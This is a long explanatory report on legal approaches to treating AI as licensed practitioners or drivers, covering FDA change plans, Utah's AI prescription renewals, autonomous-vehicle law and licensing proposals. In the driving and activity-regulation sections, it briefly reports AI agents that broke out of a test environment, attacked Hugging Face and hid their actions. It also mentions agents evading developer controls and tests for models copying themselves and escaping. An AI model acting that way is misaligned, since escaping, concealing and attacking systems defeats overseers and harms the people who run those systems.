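- **The method.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each version and release it, and what results a version must achieve.
- **The effects.** The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and how it will control the risks.

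Suppose a company sells a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan sets aside 1,500 X-rays for testing and keeps them out of the training data. Of these, 500 show a collapsed lung and 1,000 do not.

Under the plan, the tool's sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs it finds, must not fall below 90%. The whole 95% confidence interval must be above that floor, to allow for chance in the selection of X-rays. The tool's specificity, the share of X-rays without a collapsed lung that it correctly passes, must be at least 85% on the test set.

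| Version | Collapsed lungs found | Sensitivity, with 95% interval | False alarms | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 460 of 500 | 92% (89.6–94.4%) | 120 of 1,000 | 88% | Fails on sensitivity |
| B | 470 of 500 | 94% (91.9–96.1%) | 180 of 1,000 | 82% | Fails on specificity |
| C | 470 of 500 | 94% (91.9–96.1%) | 120 of 1,000 | 88% | Passes |

Version A's sensitivity of 92% is above the 90% minimum, but it still fails. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500), or about 2.4 percentage points, so its true sensitivity could be slightly below 90%. Version B finds more collapsed lungs, but partly by flagging more X-rays, and it fails the second limit. Without that limit, the company could have met the first by making the tool flag almost every X-ray. The company can release only version C without a new application.

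Under the plan, the company still needs a separate review before it can give the tool a new purpose, such as finding tumours, or offer it to patients for use at home. The plan also cannot guarantee that the test X-rays resemble those in every hospital. If the company tries dozens of versions on the same 1,500 images, one may pass by luck, so a good plan limits how often the company can reuse them.

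This resembles the EU's rule on planned changes, except that the FDA reviews the X-ray company's limits in advance, while the maker of a credit-scoring system in Europe sets its own.

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but only a few dozen were known to have such a plan. The guidance allows plans for automatic updates, including versions adapted to a particular hospital. But through 2025 the publicly described plans generally covered versions that the maker would train and test before release, and no cleared device was publicly known to learn continuously from its patients.

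### A bill to let AI prescribe

FDA clearance does not allow a device to prescribe. Federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law" for many drugs, and states decide who qualifies.

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, proposed including AI among these practitioners. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would allow an AI system to prescribe a drug if a state statute authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The bill would therefore combine the two framings, with the FDA checking the product and the state granting permission to practise.

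The bill would not set an exam, require supervision or decide who pays for a wrong prescription. *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA approved drugs*, an article on the website of the bill's sponsor, Rep. David Schweikert, notes that the bill also does not specify which drugs AI could prescribe or in what settings. States could answer these questions in their own laws, but if a state wrote a careless law, the only federal requirement would be FDA authorisation.

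Congress did not pass a 2023 version of the bill. The current one went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it remained, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Utah's trials of AI prescriptions

Utah acted without waiting for Congress. A 2024 state law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions.

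A patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription or pill bottle. The software checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances. The service costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

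Utah let the software renew prescriptions without giving it a licence. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice for these renewals. It made a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on the renewals but who have no contact with the patients.

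The arrangement works much like a probationary licence, because it limits what the software may do, requires monthly reports and reduces supervision in stages. But the office can end it at any time and for any reason, whereas a medical board needs grounds to revoke a doctor's licence. The agreement was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more.

Utah has since approved other trials, including one by Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and one by Nolla Health, whose software can also issue first prescriptions for acne creams.

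| Company | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews each one afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, checked daily | A sample each week |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases will be checked in the second stage of Doctronic's trial, which would be a much weaker check than the one in the signed agreement. Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first stage.

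Doctronic's early results are encouraging but limited. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91%. That doctor or a second one thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The doctors worked with Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, including about 22 that neither doctor supported. If reviewers later checked a random 5–10% of renewals, they would see only one or two of the 22. Some of the 22 may be harmless differences of opinion, but sampling would be a poor way to find rare, serious mistakes.

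The required standard also varies between trials. Legion must achieve more than 98% agreement with doctors in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's trial terms list agreement with doctors as a benchmark but set no pass mark. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet Legion's first threshold, although the two companies may measure agreement differently.

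### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that prescription renewals are reserved for licensed practitioners because each one requires a fresh clinical judgement. A patient who keeps renewing a prescription without proper assessment could spend years on the wrong treatment.

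The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answered the board's immediate safety concern but not its objection to the later stages, when the software would act first.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a fuller answer in May. It pointed out that doctors often renew prescriptions with little individual review and that Utah pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. It conceded that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person, and that full medical records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's software does. The office still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records, because many Utah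 adults have no regular doctor.

The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, since a rushed doctor may ask fewer questions than the software, but it does not show that the software can detect unusual cases. The office accepted part of this concern by proposing to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to require extra questions about bleeding before the software renews blood thinners. It has since set up a joint working group with the board.

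### What a state cannot waive

Utah can suspend its own licensing rules but not federal law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically prevent AI from handling prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The companies therefore depend on the FDA not intervening, and a new commissioner could decide otherwise.

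Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that Nolla's trial raises the question of whether its software is a device that needed FDA review. There is a strong argument that it is, because the software fits poorly with the Cures Act exemption. It uses photographs of the patient's face, serves patients directly and will eventually prescribe before a doctor looks at the case. Nolla says the software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, which reduces the risk, but there would still be no doctor looking at the case before the software prescribes.

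### Testing AI like a doctor

Some doctors and legal scholars have proposed in medical journals that governments go further than Utah and license AI systems much as they license clinicians. A system would pass exams, practise under supervision, receive permission for a defined range of work and undergo periodic re-examination. A regulator could suspend it for poor performance.

Such a licence is attractive mainly because it could cover general medical AI. The FDA could test IDx-DR on one disease, but it could not test a general system separately on every complaint a patient might bring. Medical boards cannot test doctors on every complaint either, so they test a sample of what each doctor knows, require years of supervised training and trust the doctor to handle the rest.

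That trust is harder to justify for software. An examiner can assume that a person who understands heart failure also understands that a patient may have misread a pill bottle, but an AI system can pass a difficult exam and still fail at something easy. Supervised practice is therefore a better test than an exam, especially if it includes patients who are confused, give contradictory answers or try to get drugs they don't need.

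Re-examination would also have to work differently, because a company can replace an AI model overnight, whereas doctors change gradually. A regulator would have to examine each significant new version or approve limits on change in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans. Much of the licence would then resemble device regulation.

A licence could add continuing control over practice. After a series of bad first prescriptions, for example, a board could restrict a system to renewals without ordering the company to withdraw it. Suspending a widely used system would be more disruptive than suspending one doctor, though, because it could leave thousands of patients without a prescriber on the same day.

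### Reserving the work or the title

Illinois took the opposite approach from Utah in August 2025, when it prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, though using it for records sometimes requires the client's consent. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it produces. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

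The law does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material, which leaves it unclear whether it covers a general chatbot whose users tell it about their depression. If the chatbot's maker does not advertise therapy, the state may struggle to show that it is offering therapy, even though the conversations could be much the same as those with a chatbot advertised for that purpose.

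California's law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars AI companies from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the advice or care, and the professions' licensing boards can enforce it. A chatbot may discuss chest pain but may not present itself as a doctor. The law protects patients from deception without depriving them of information, but it does little for someone who knows they are talking to software and follows its bad advice.

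### When a doctor follows or ignores the software

A doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the treatment, and a court still judges it by the professional standard of care. The software's recommendation may be evidence, but it does not replace the standard. Suppose it recommends a dose for an infection and the patient is then harmed:

| Dose the software recommends | What the doctor does | Likely outcome |
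|---|---|---|
| The usual dose | Follows it | Not liable, because the treatment met the standard |
| The usual dose | Gives an unusual dose instead | Liable, unless there was a sound medical reason |
| An unusual dose | Follows it | Liable, unless there was a sound medical reason |
| An unusual dose | Gives the usual dose instead | Not liable, even if the software was right |

A doctor is safest following the software only when it agrees with normal practice. This protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from using AI where it might improve on that practice. This could change as AI becomes more common. If most competent doctors come to use a tool that spots dangerous drug combinations, a doctor who doesn't use it may fall below the standard.

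Patients can also sue the hospital that employs the doctor or the company that made the software. The company can defend itself by showing that it warned the doctor, because in most states that generally satisfies a prescription drug or device maker's duty to warn. The doctor is supposed to pass on the relevant risks. Federal law may also block some state claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. But most AI devices are cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing device, a route that gives the maker much less protection.

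### When no doctor is present

If Doctronic's software renews a prescription on its own, no doctor has made a decision that a court can compare with normal practice, but a doctor's name still appears on the renewal. Utah's licensing division has promised not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber. However, the agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms, so a patient could still argue that a careful doctor would not allow their name on prescriptions they had never seen.

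The company is the more obvious defendant. But in May the state's AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the limit to exceed $200. If a bad renewal led to an $80,000 hospital bill and a court enforced the limit, the patient would recover $200.

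The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The company could no longer rely on a doctor to pass on its warnings, so it would have to explain the risks to patients directly.

A malpractice standard would be easier to apply to software that renews prescriptions than to the engineers who build AI. Suppose the software renews a blood thinner without asking about bleeding, and the patient has a haemorrhage. To prove a product defect, the patient might need experts to explain how the model works or to propose a better design. In a malpractice claim, a doctor could testify that competent doctors ask about bleeding before renewing that drug.

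## Automated vehicles: the software as driver

The law reserves driving, like prescribing drugs, for licensed people. Utah let software renew prescriptions without a licence, but lawmakers have come closer to treating driving software as a licensed driver.

In the United States, the federal government has long set safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write the traffic rules. A driverless car's software is both the driver and part of the vehicle, so it could come under either set of rules.

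### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015 Google asked the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, how a car without a steering wheel or pedals could meet standards written for human drivers. Those standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in Google's car fit that description.

NHTSA (2016) replied in February that it would treat the driving software as the driver. It reasoned that because no occupant could drive the car, it made more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". In the same paragraph, NHTSA also called the software an item of motor vehicle equipment, so it treated the software as both the driver and a part of the car.

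The answer helped Google less than it seemed to. The rear visibility standard requires a car to show the driver what is behind it. NHTSA agreed that the car could send this information to the software, but it had no test for whether the software detected enough, so it could not accept that the car complied. The braking standard required a foot control, so a car braked only by software could not comply. Google would need new rules, or temporary exemptions based on evidence that its design was equally safe. NHTSA also limited its interpretation to the design Google had described.

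Korosec (2016), in *The Artificial Intelligence in Google's Self-Driving Cars Now Qualifies as Legal Driver*, reported that the software could be a driver under federal law, but this was true only for certain equipment standards. NHTSA did not approve the car, license the software or decide who would be responsible for a crash or for running a red light.

### Naming an operator

State traffic laws impose duties on a vehicle's driver or operator, so states had to decide who that was when the driver's seat was empty. They chose different answers:

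- **Texas**, in 2017, made the owner of the driving system the operator for the purpose of traffic law. It also deemed the system itself to be licensed to drive.
- **Florida**, in 2019, generally made the system the operator whenever it is driving.
- **California** treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024).

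The Texas law came close to creating a licensed agent, but only in its wording. The software took no driving test and received no licence that an official could suspend. The wording only prevented anyone from arguing that a driverless car was driving illegally without a licence. In 2025 Texas added a permission that companies must actually obtain before they run driverless vehicles commercially.

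A state that calls the software the operator must also make a person or company answerable for it, as Texas did. Otherwise, if a driverless taxi runs a red light, the operator that broke the law is software, which cannot pay the fine or appear in court.

### Traffic violations in California

California's definition did not solve the problem either, because police could ticket only human drivers, according to the news site Mission Local. In 2024, state assembly member Phil Ting proposed ticketing the manufacturer instead. California counts the company that adds the driving technology to a finished car as the manufacturer, so the tickets would usually go to a robotaxi company such as Waymo, not the carmaker.

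The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, opposed the plan. In a letter for the council, Jasperson (2024) explained that traffic courts collect unpaid fines by methods such as taking money from wages, and can suspend a driver's licence. These methods do not clearly work against a manufacturer. Going through the courts was also a slow way to tell a company that its cars were malfunctioning. Ting replaced the tickets with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the council dropped its opposition.

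Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026. An officer can leave one with the car's registration papers, and the company must send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous and asked for a priority review, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV then investigates. It may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026).

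A notice carries no fine. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, compared it to a "courtesy note". Ting replied that fines would become a cost of doing business, and that he wanted to get information to the department.

Ting was right that a violation by software means something different from a violation by a person. If one taxi misreads a temporary traffic light, every taxi with the same software may do so, and the department can act against the whole fleet. But this is not an argument against fines, since California could have both sent the notice to the department and fined the company.

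California's permit in some ways resembles a driving licence, but it is issued to the company rather than the software. Under rules approved in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the company must present a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. The department can limit a fleet's size, its speed, or where and in what weather it drives. A manufacturer must also have $5 million of insurance or equivalent security.

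### Why Britain replaced the driver's liability

Britain wrote a more complete scheme. In January 2022, *Automated Vehicles*, a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, recommended that a person sitting in a self-driving car should no longer be responsible for how it drives. The commissions, which advise on law reform, based this partly on research into what they call the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and they respond poorly to danger once their attention has wandered. The commissions concluded that it would be wrong to punish people in the car for failing to notice a problem.

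This reasoning led the commissions to reject laws that let the person in the driving seat stop watching the road but still expect them to react to some events. German law expects a reaction to "obvious circumstances" even if the car has not asked for help, and French law expects a reaction to emergency vehicles. The commissions objected that someone told not to watch the road may not hear a siren over loud music, or may be deaf.

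They also wanted to deal with bad driving by software through regulation instead of criminal trials. A regulator and the company could find out what had gone wrong and prevent it from happening again. A criminal court mainly decides whether to punish someone, and punishing the person in the seat would not improve the software.

### The British scheme, step by step

Parliament followed most of this advice in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Suppose a carmaker develops a system that drives on motorways while the owner reads a book.

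The car must first pass the self-driving test, which requires it to be able to travel "safely and legally" while nobody controls it or monitors the road in order to step in. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so the car could pass for dry motorways and fail for country lanes.

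If the car passes, the transport secretary can authorise that vehicle or every vehicle of its type. The authorisation specifies how the system switches on, where it may drive, and whether someone must be in a position to take over. It takes effect when the government enters it in a public register.

The register also names the company that the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, which answers for the driving. The company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to do the job. It must make sure the car continues to pass the test. If a software update made the car worse at changing lanes, the company would have to fix the problem, even if the car had driven perfectly when the government authorised it.

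The owner becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. Under the Act, the owner then commits no offence if the car speeds or drives carelessly. The car may require the owner to take over, but must allow enough time to do so. The Law Commissions cited reviews suggesting that ten seconds may be adequate. A car at 70 miles an hour travels about 310 metres in that time. An owner who doesn't respond in time loses the immunity, but the car must still deal safely with the situation, for example by stopping.

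A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, only passengers. The Act therefore lets the government license an operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator can be a different company from the one responsible for the driving.

| Event | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | The company named in the register |
| The owner leaves the car parked illegally | The owner |
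| The owner disables a safeguard so that the system works on a road where it is not authorised | The owner, who loses the immunity |
| A driverless taxi breaks down and the control room ignores the alert | The licensed operator |
| The car injures a cyclist while driving itself | The insurer pays, and can then claim from whoever was at fault |

The first row depends on wording in the Act that avoids LawAI's objection that software has no legal duty to break. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. The software needs no duty of its own, because the law applies the duty a human driver would have had and takes action against a company.

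Under the Act, officials must also assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. This works for speeding and careless driving, which do not require intent. It would work less well for hacking, because the law there often requires intent, as Ohm told the US Senate.

After an infraction, the government can order the company to change its system, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds it, commits a crime, and so does a senior manager who agrees to this. The Act's harshest punishment is for deceiving the regulator in this way, not for a mistake in the driving. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a danger that then killed or seriously injured someone.

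Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim directly, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

Germany kept an individual in a role similar to that of Britain's licensed operator. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it is stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, which reduces the problem of passivity. But one person's attention still matters a great deal, and an organisation can better provide round-the-clock cover and pay for a failure.

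### What was in operation by late 2026

Britain has not yet authorised a vehicle under the Act, because the government cannot do so until its safety principles take effect. It published ten draft principles in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation on them closed on 9 September. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects the whole scheme to be working in the second half of 2027. Restrictions on how companies may advertise automated vehicles will start earlier, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

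A separate permit for driverless passenger services has been available since May 2026, but no service was using it by early September. Uber's first London robotaxis, which use technology from the British company Wayve, run under ordinary private hire licences. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the law therefore requires a human driver.

The need for local consent may also slow the permits. The government issues them, but in London it needs the agreement of Transport for London, which had not published its criteria by October. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the city should issue the permits itself, as it does for taxis. The committee also doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads.

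### Holding a computer driver to a human standard

Most American states have nothing like Britain's direct claim against the insurer, so someone hit by a driverless car may have to sue the manufacturer for a defective product. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, think such lawsuits are the wrong way to handle everyday crashes.

They propose that the law treat the software as a "computer driver" that can be negligent, as a legal fiction that would not make the software a legal person. The manufacturer would pay if a court found that the software drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances.

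Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that calling driving software a driver also has a constitutional advantage, because it would leave the states to decide who is liable. If the law treated the software only as equipment, that responsibility could shift to the federal government, which regulates equipment.

Suppose a driverless taxi turns right and hits a cyclist who is going straight and has the right of way. She breaks her arm, her medical bills come to $40,000, and a street camera records the crash.

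| Claim | What the cyclist must prove | Her main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if a human had been driving | The driver owed her a duty of care, drove carelessly and injured her as a result | The recording |
| Negligence by a computer driver | A careful human would have given way, and the taxi's failure to do so injured her | The recording |
| Product liability for a faulty design | The design was defective, which in many states means showing a reasonable alternative, and the defect injured her | Software records and expert testimony |
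| Claim against the insurer, if the crash had happened in Britain | The taxi caused the accident while driving itself | The recording and the taxi's data |

Courts have long accepted that drivers owe other road users a duty of care, as *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) points out, so the duty is rarely in dispute. The cyclist's case against a human or computer driver would therefore depend mostly on the recording. For a claim about the design, she might have to pay experts $100,000 to analyse the software, more than twice what she would recover for her medical bills.

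Product liability is sometimes less demanding. American judges can sometimes infer a defect from an accident that would not normally happen without one, and driving into a visible cyclist might qualify. The manufacturer could reply that its software makes millions of such turns safely and that no known design would have prevented this error. That reply would fail against a negligence claim, because a human driver cannot excuse a careless turn by pointing to years of safe driving.

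The human standard helps victims less when software could do better than any person. Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second). The stopping distance is the distance the car covers before braking starts plus the braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the braking distance is 13.4² ÷ 14, or about 12.8 metres.

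- An attentive human who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 33 metres and hits the child.
- The car's software reacts in 1.2 seconds, needs about 29 metres and also hits the child.
- A competitor's software reacts in 0.5 seconds, needs about 19.5 metres and stops in time.

The computer driver was not negligent, because it reacted faster than a careful human would have. But the child's family could use the competitor's software as evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The family would do better under product liability than under negligence, which is a good reason to keep both claims. Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) agrees that product liability should keep its usual role.

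Cars that share the driving with a person raise another problem, because the manufacturer can blame the person for not taking over. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman propose rules for when responsibility passes from the computer to the human. Under these rules, a court could not find that the human was negligent during part of the handover. Without such a rule, a manufacturer could design a car that hands back control a second before every crash and then blame its owner.

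### What driving has that most AI agents lack

Driving suited this treatment because it is one task. An official can authorise a car for dry motorways and test it there, but no single test covers the work of a general office agent. A government could authorise an agent for one job at a time, as Utah does with prescription renewals, but companies buy general agents largely because the agents can do many different jobs.

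Drivers also provide a benchmark. Police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, and most jurors know what careful driving looks like. Even so, people who responded to the Law Commissions disagreed about how safe automated cars should be, suggesting anything from 5% to 75% safer than human drivers. Some argued that an automated bus should match other buses, which are much safer than cars. Agents that do familiar work such as bookkeeping also have a human benchmark, although few countries count bookkeeping errors as they count road deaths. There is no obvious benchmark for a thousand copies of an agent working together faster than any office could.

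British law has required drivers to insure against injuring other people since 1930, so Parliament could give victims of automated cars a direct claim against insurers by adapting an existing system. Owners of AI agents generally don't have to carry such insurance. A legislature could require it, as the European Parliament suggested for some robots in 2017, but insurers would have little claims history to base prices on, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

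A legislature could also require registration. The cyclist can use the taxi's number plate to find out who is responsible for it, and a police officer can see what the taxi did. An agent that breaks into a server leaves no such identifier, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done. A register of software agents would need a way to link each action to an entry, and an agent already evading its developer's controls might remove that link.

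## Regulating the activity: Canada, China and licensing proposals in the US Congress

Britain's licences for companies that run driverless taxis apply to only one activity. Canada's government tried to regulate most commercial work on AI, and China regulates companies that offer generative AI to the public. In the United States, two senators proposed in 2023 to require a licence for companies developing the most powerful models, but the main bills of 2025 and 2026 do not require one.

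One clear advantage of regulating an activity is that a law on developing or using models can cover a model that a company is still testing, which a law that applies when the company sells it may not. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had broken out of a test environment.

### Canada's "regulated activity"

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. A guide by the law firm Gowling WLG explains that the Act would have applied to anyone carrying out a "regulated activity" in the course of international or interprovincial trade. There were two kinds:

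- processing data about human activities, or making such data available, in order to design, develop or use an AI system;
- designing or developing an AI system, making it available for use, or managing its operation.

The wording about trade reflects the Canadian constitution, which gives the federal Parliament power over trade between provinces but leaves most local business to the provinces. EU lawmakers also relied on a power over trade, but they wrote a product law, while Canada's drafters described what people do with AI.

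If a company in Toronto had developed a CV-screening tool and an employer in Vancouver had run it, both would have had duties, the company for designing the system and the employer probably for managing its operation. If the tool was "high-impact", they would have had to reduce the risk of harm and biased results, check that their precautions worked and keep records. According to the law firm Blakes, they would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the tool and notify the minister if it caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Neither would have needed permission to start, but the minister could have ordered them to stop if the tool created a serious risk of imminent harm.

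The bill's main weakness was that it did not define "high-impact". The government planned to define it later by regulation, so members of Parliament could not tell which systems the main duties would cover. The bill also defined harm only as injury, damage or financial loss to an individual, which left out harm to a community or an election. Blakes pointed out that the new AI commissioner, unlike Canada's privacy commissioner, would not be independent of the government. The commissioner would have worked for the minister of industry, whose department also promotes the AI business.

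In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave the committee studying the bill a set of amendments, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023). The new definition classed a system as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule, including employment and health care (marked-up text by the law firm DWW, 2023). This brought Canada much closer to the EU's method. A law on activities still has to separate dangerous activities from harmless ones, and the government did so by borrowing the idea of intended use from product law.

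Even with the amendments, the campaign group OpenMedia, along with other organisations and academics, called the Act "fundamentally broken" and wanted Parliament to separate it from Bill C-27 and consult the public. The committee had not finished with the bill when the governor general prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025 at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends a session, and unfinished government bills lapse unless Parliament revives them, as Aona AI's *Canada AIDA* notes.

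The bill's failure is weak evidence against regulating AI as an activity. Critics of the bill objected mainly to the missing definitions, the lack of consultation and the commissioner's position, and a different kind of law could have had the same faults.

### China's rules for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They refer to generative AI services, where a draft that April had referred to "products". They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

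Whether the measures apply depends on how a model is used. They do not cover a Chinese bank that uses a language model to summarise its own files, but they do if the bank puts the same model on its website as a public chatbot. If the chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the bank must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

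The provider's duties last as long as the service. It is responsible for what the model generates. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop the model from generating such content, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, for instance by suspending them.

For a public chatbot, the filing works much like a licence, because in practice companies wait for the authorities to accept it before going ahead. Baidu waited for official approval before opening its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024 the administration had accepted filings for 302 services.

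The assessment does include tests of the model. Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024, a provider must test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

China's filing requirements resemble product tests, but a filing covers only one provider's service. A company that builds its own public chatbot on a model that has already been through the process must still register the chatbot, although the procedure is simpler. By contrast, once a European company has assessed and marked its CV-screening tool, employers can use it for its stated purpose without assessing it again.

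The measures suit a government concerned mainly with what the public reads and sees. They are less suited to agents, because they would not apply to an agent that works inside a company and offers nothing to the public, even if it deleted the wrong server.

### Altman's proposal and the 2023 framework

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. He said the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects.

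Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, favoured a safety review before a system's wide release, like the FDA's review of drugs. That would mean approving each system rather than licensing the firm. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones.

Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would help, because agencies often end up serving the industries they regulate. He suggested letting injured people sue instead, as his AI LEAD Act would do.

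Four months later he nevertheless joined the subcommittee's chairman, Blumenthal, in proposing a licence. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a short outline rather than a bill, called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit companies, and people harmed by AI could sue the companies.

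The framework therefore licensed the company but made the licence depend partly on how the company handled each model. It did not specify whether the licensing body would have to approve every new model or only the company's procedures. Approving every model would delay each release, while approving only the procedures could let a well-organised company release a dangerous model.

### Arguments for and against a licence

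Most scholarly arguments for licensing concern the system rather than the firm. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency to regulate algorithms. He argued that complex algorithms resemble drugs because experts cannot predict their effects by inspecting them, and victims may struggle to trace harm back to them. He therefore expected lawsuits and state laws to respond too slowly and inconsistently. His agency would sort algorithms by risk and set standards for most of them. It would require approval before sale only for the most dangerous algorithms, which their makers would have to show to be safe and effective in trials.

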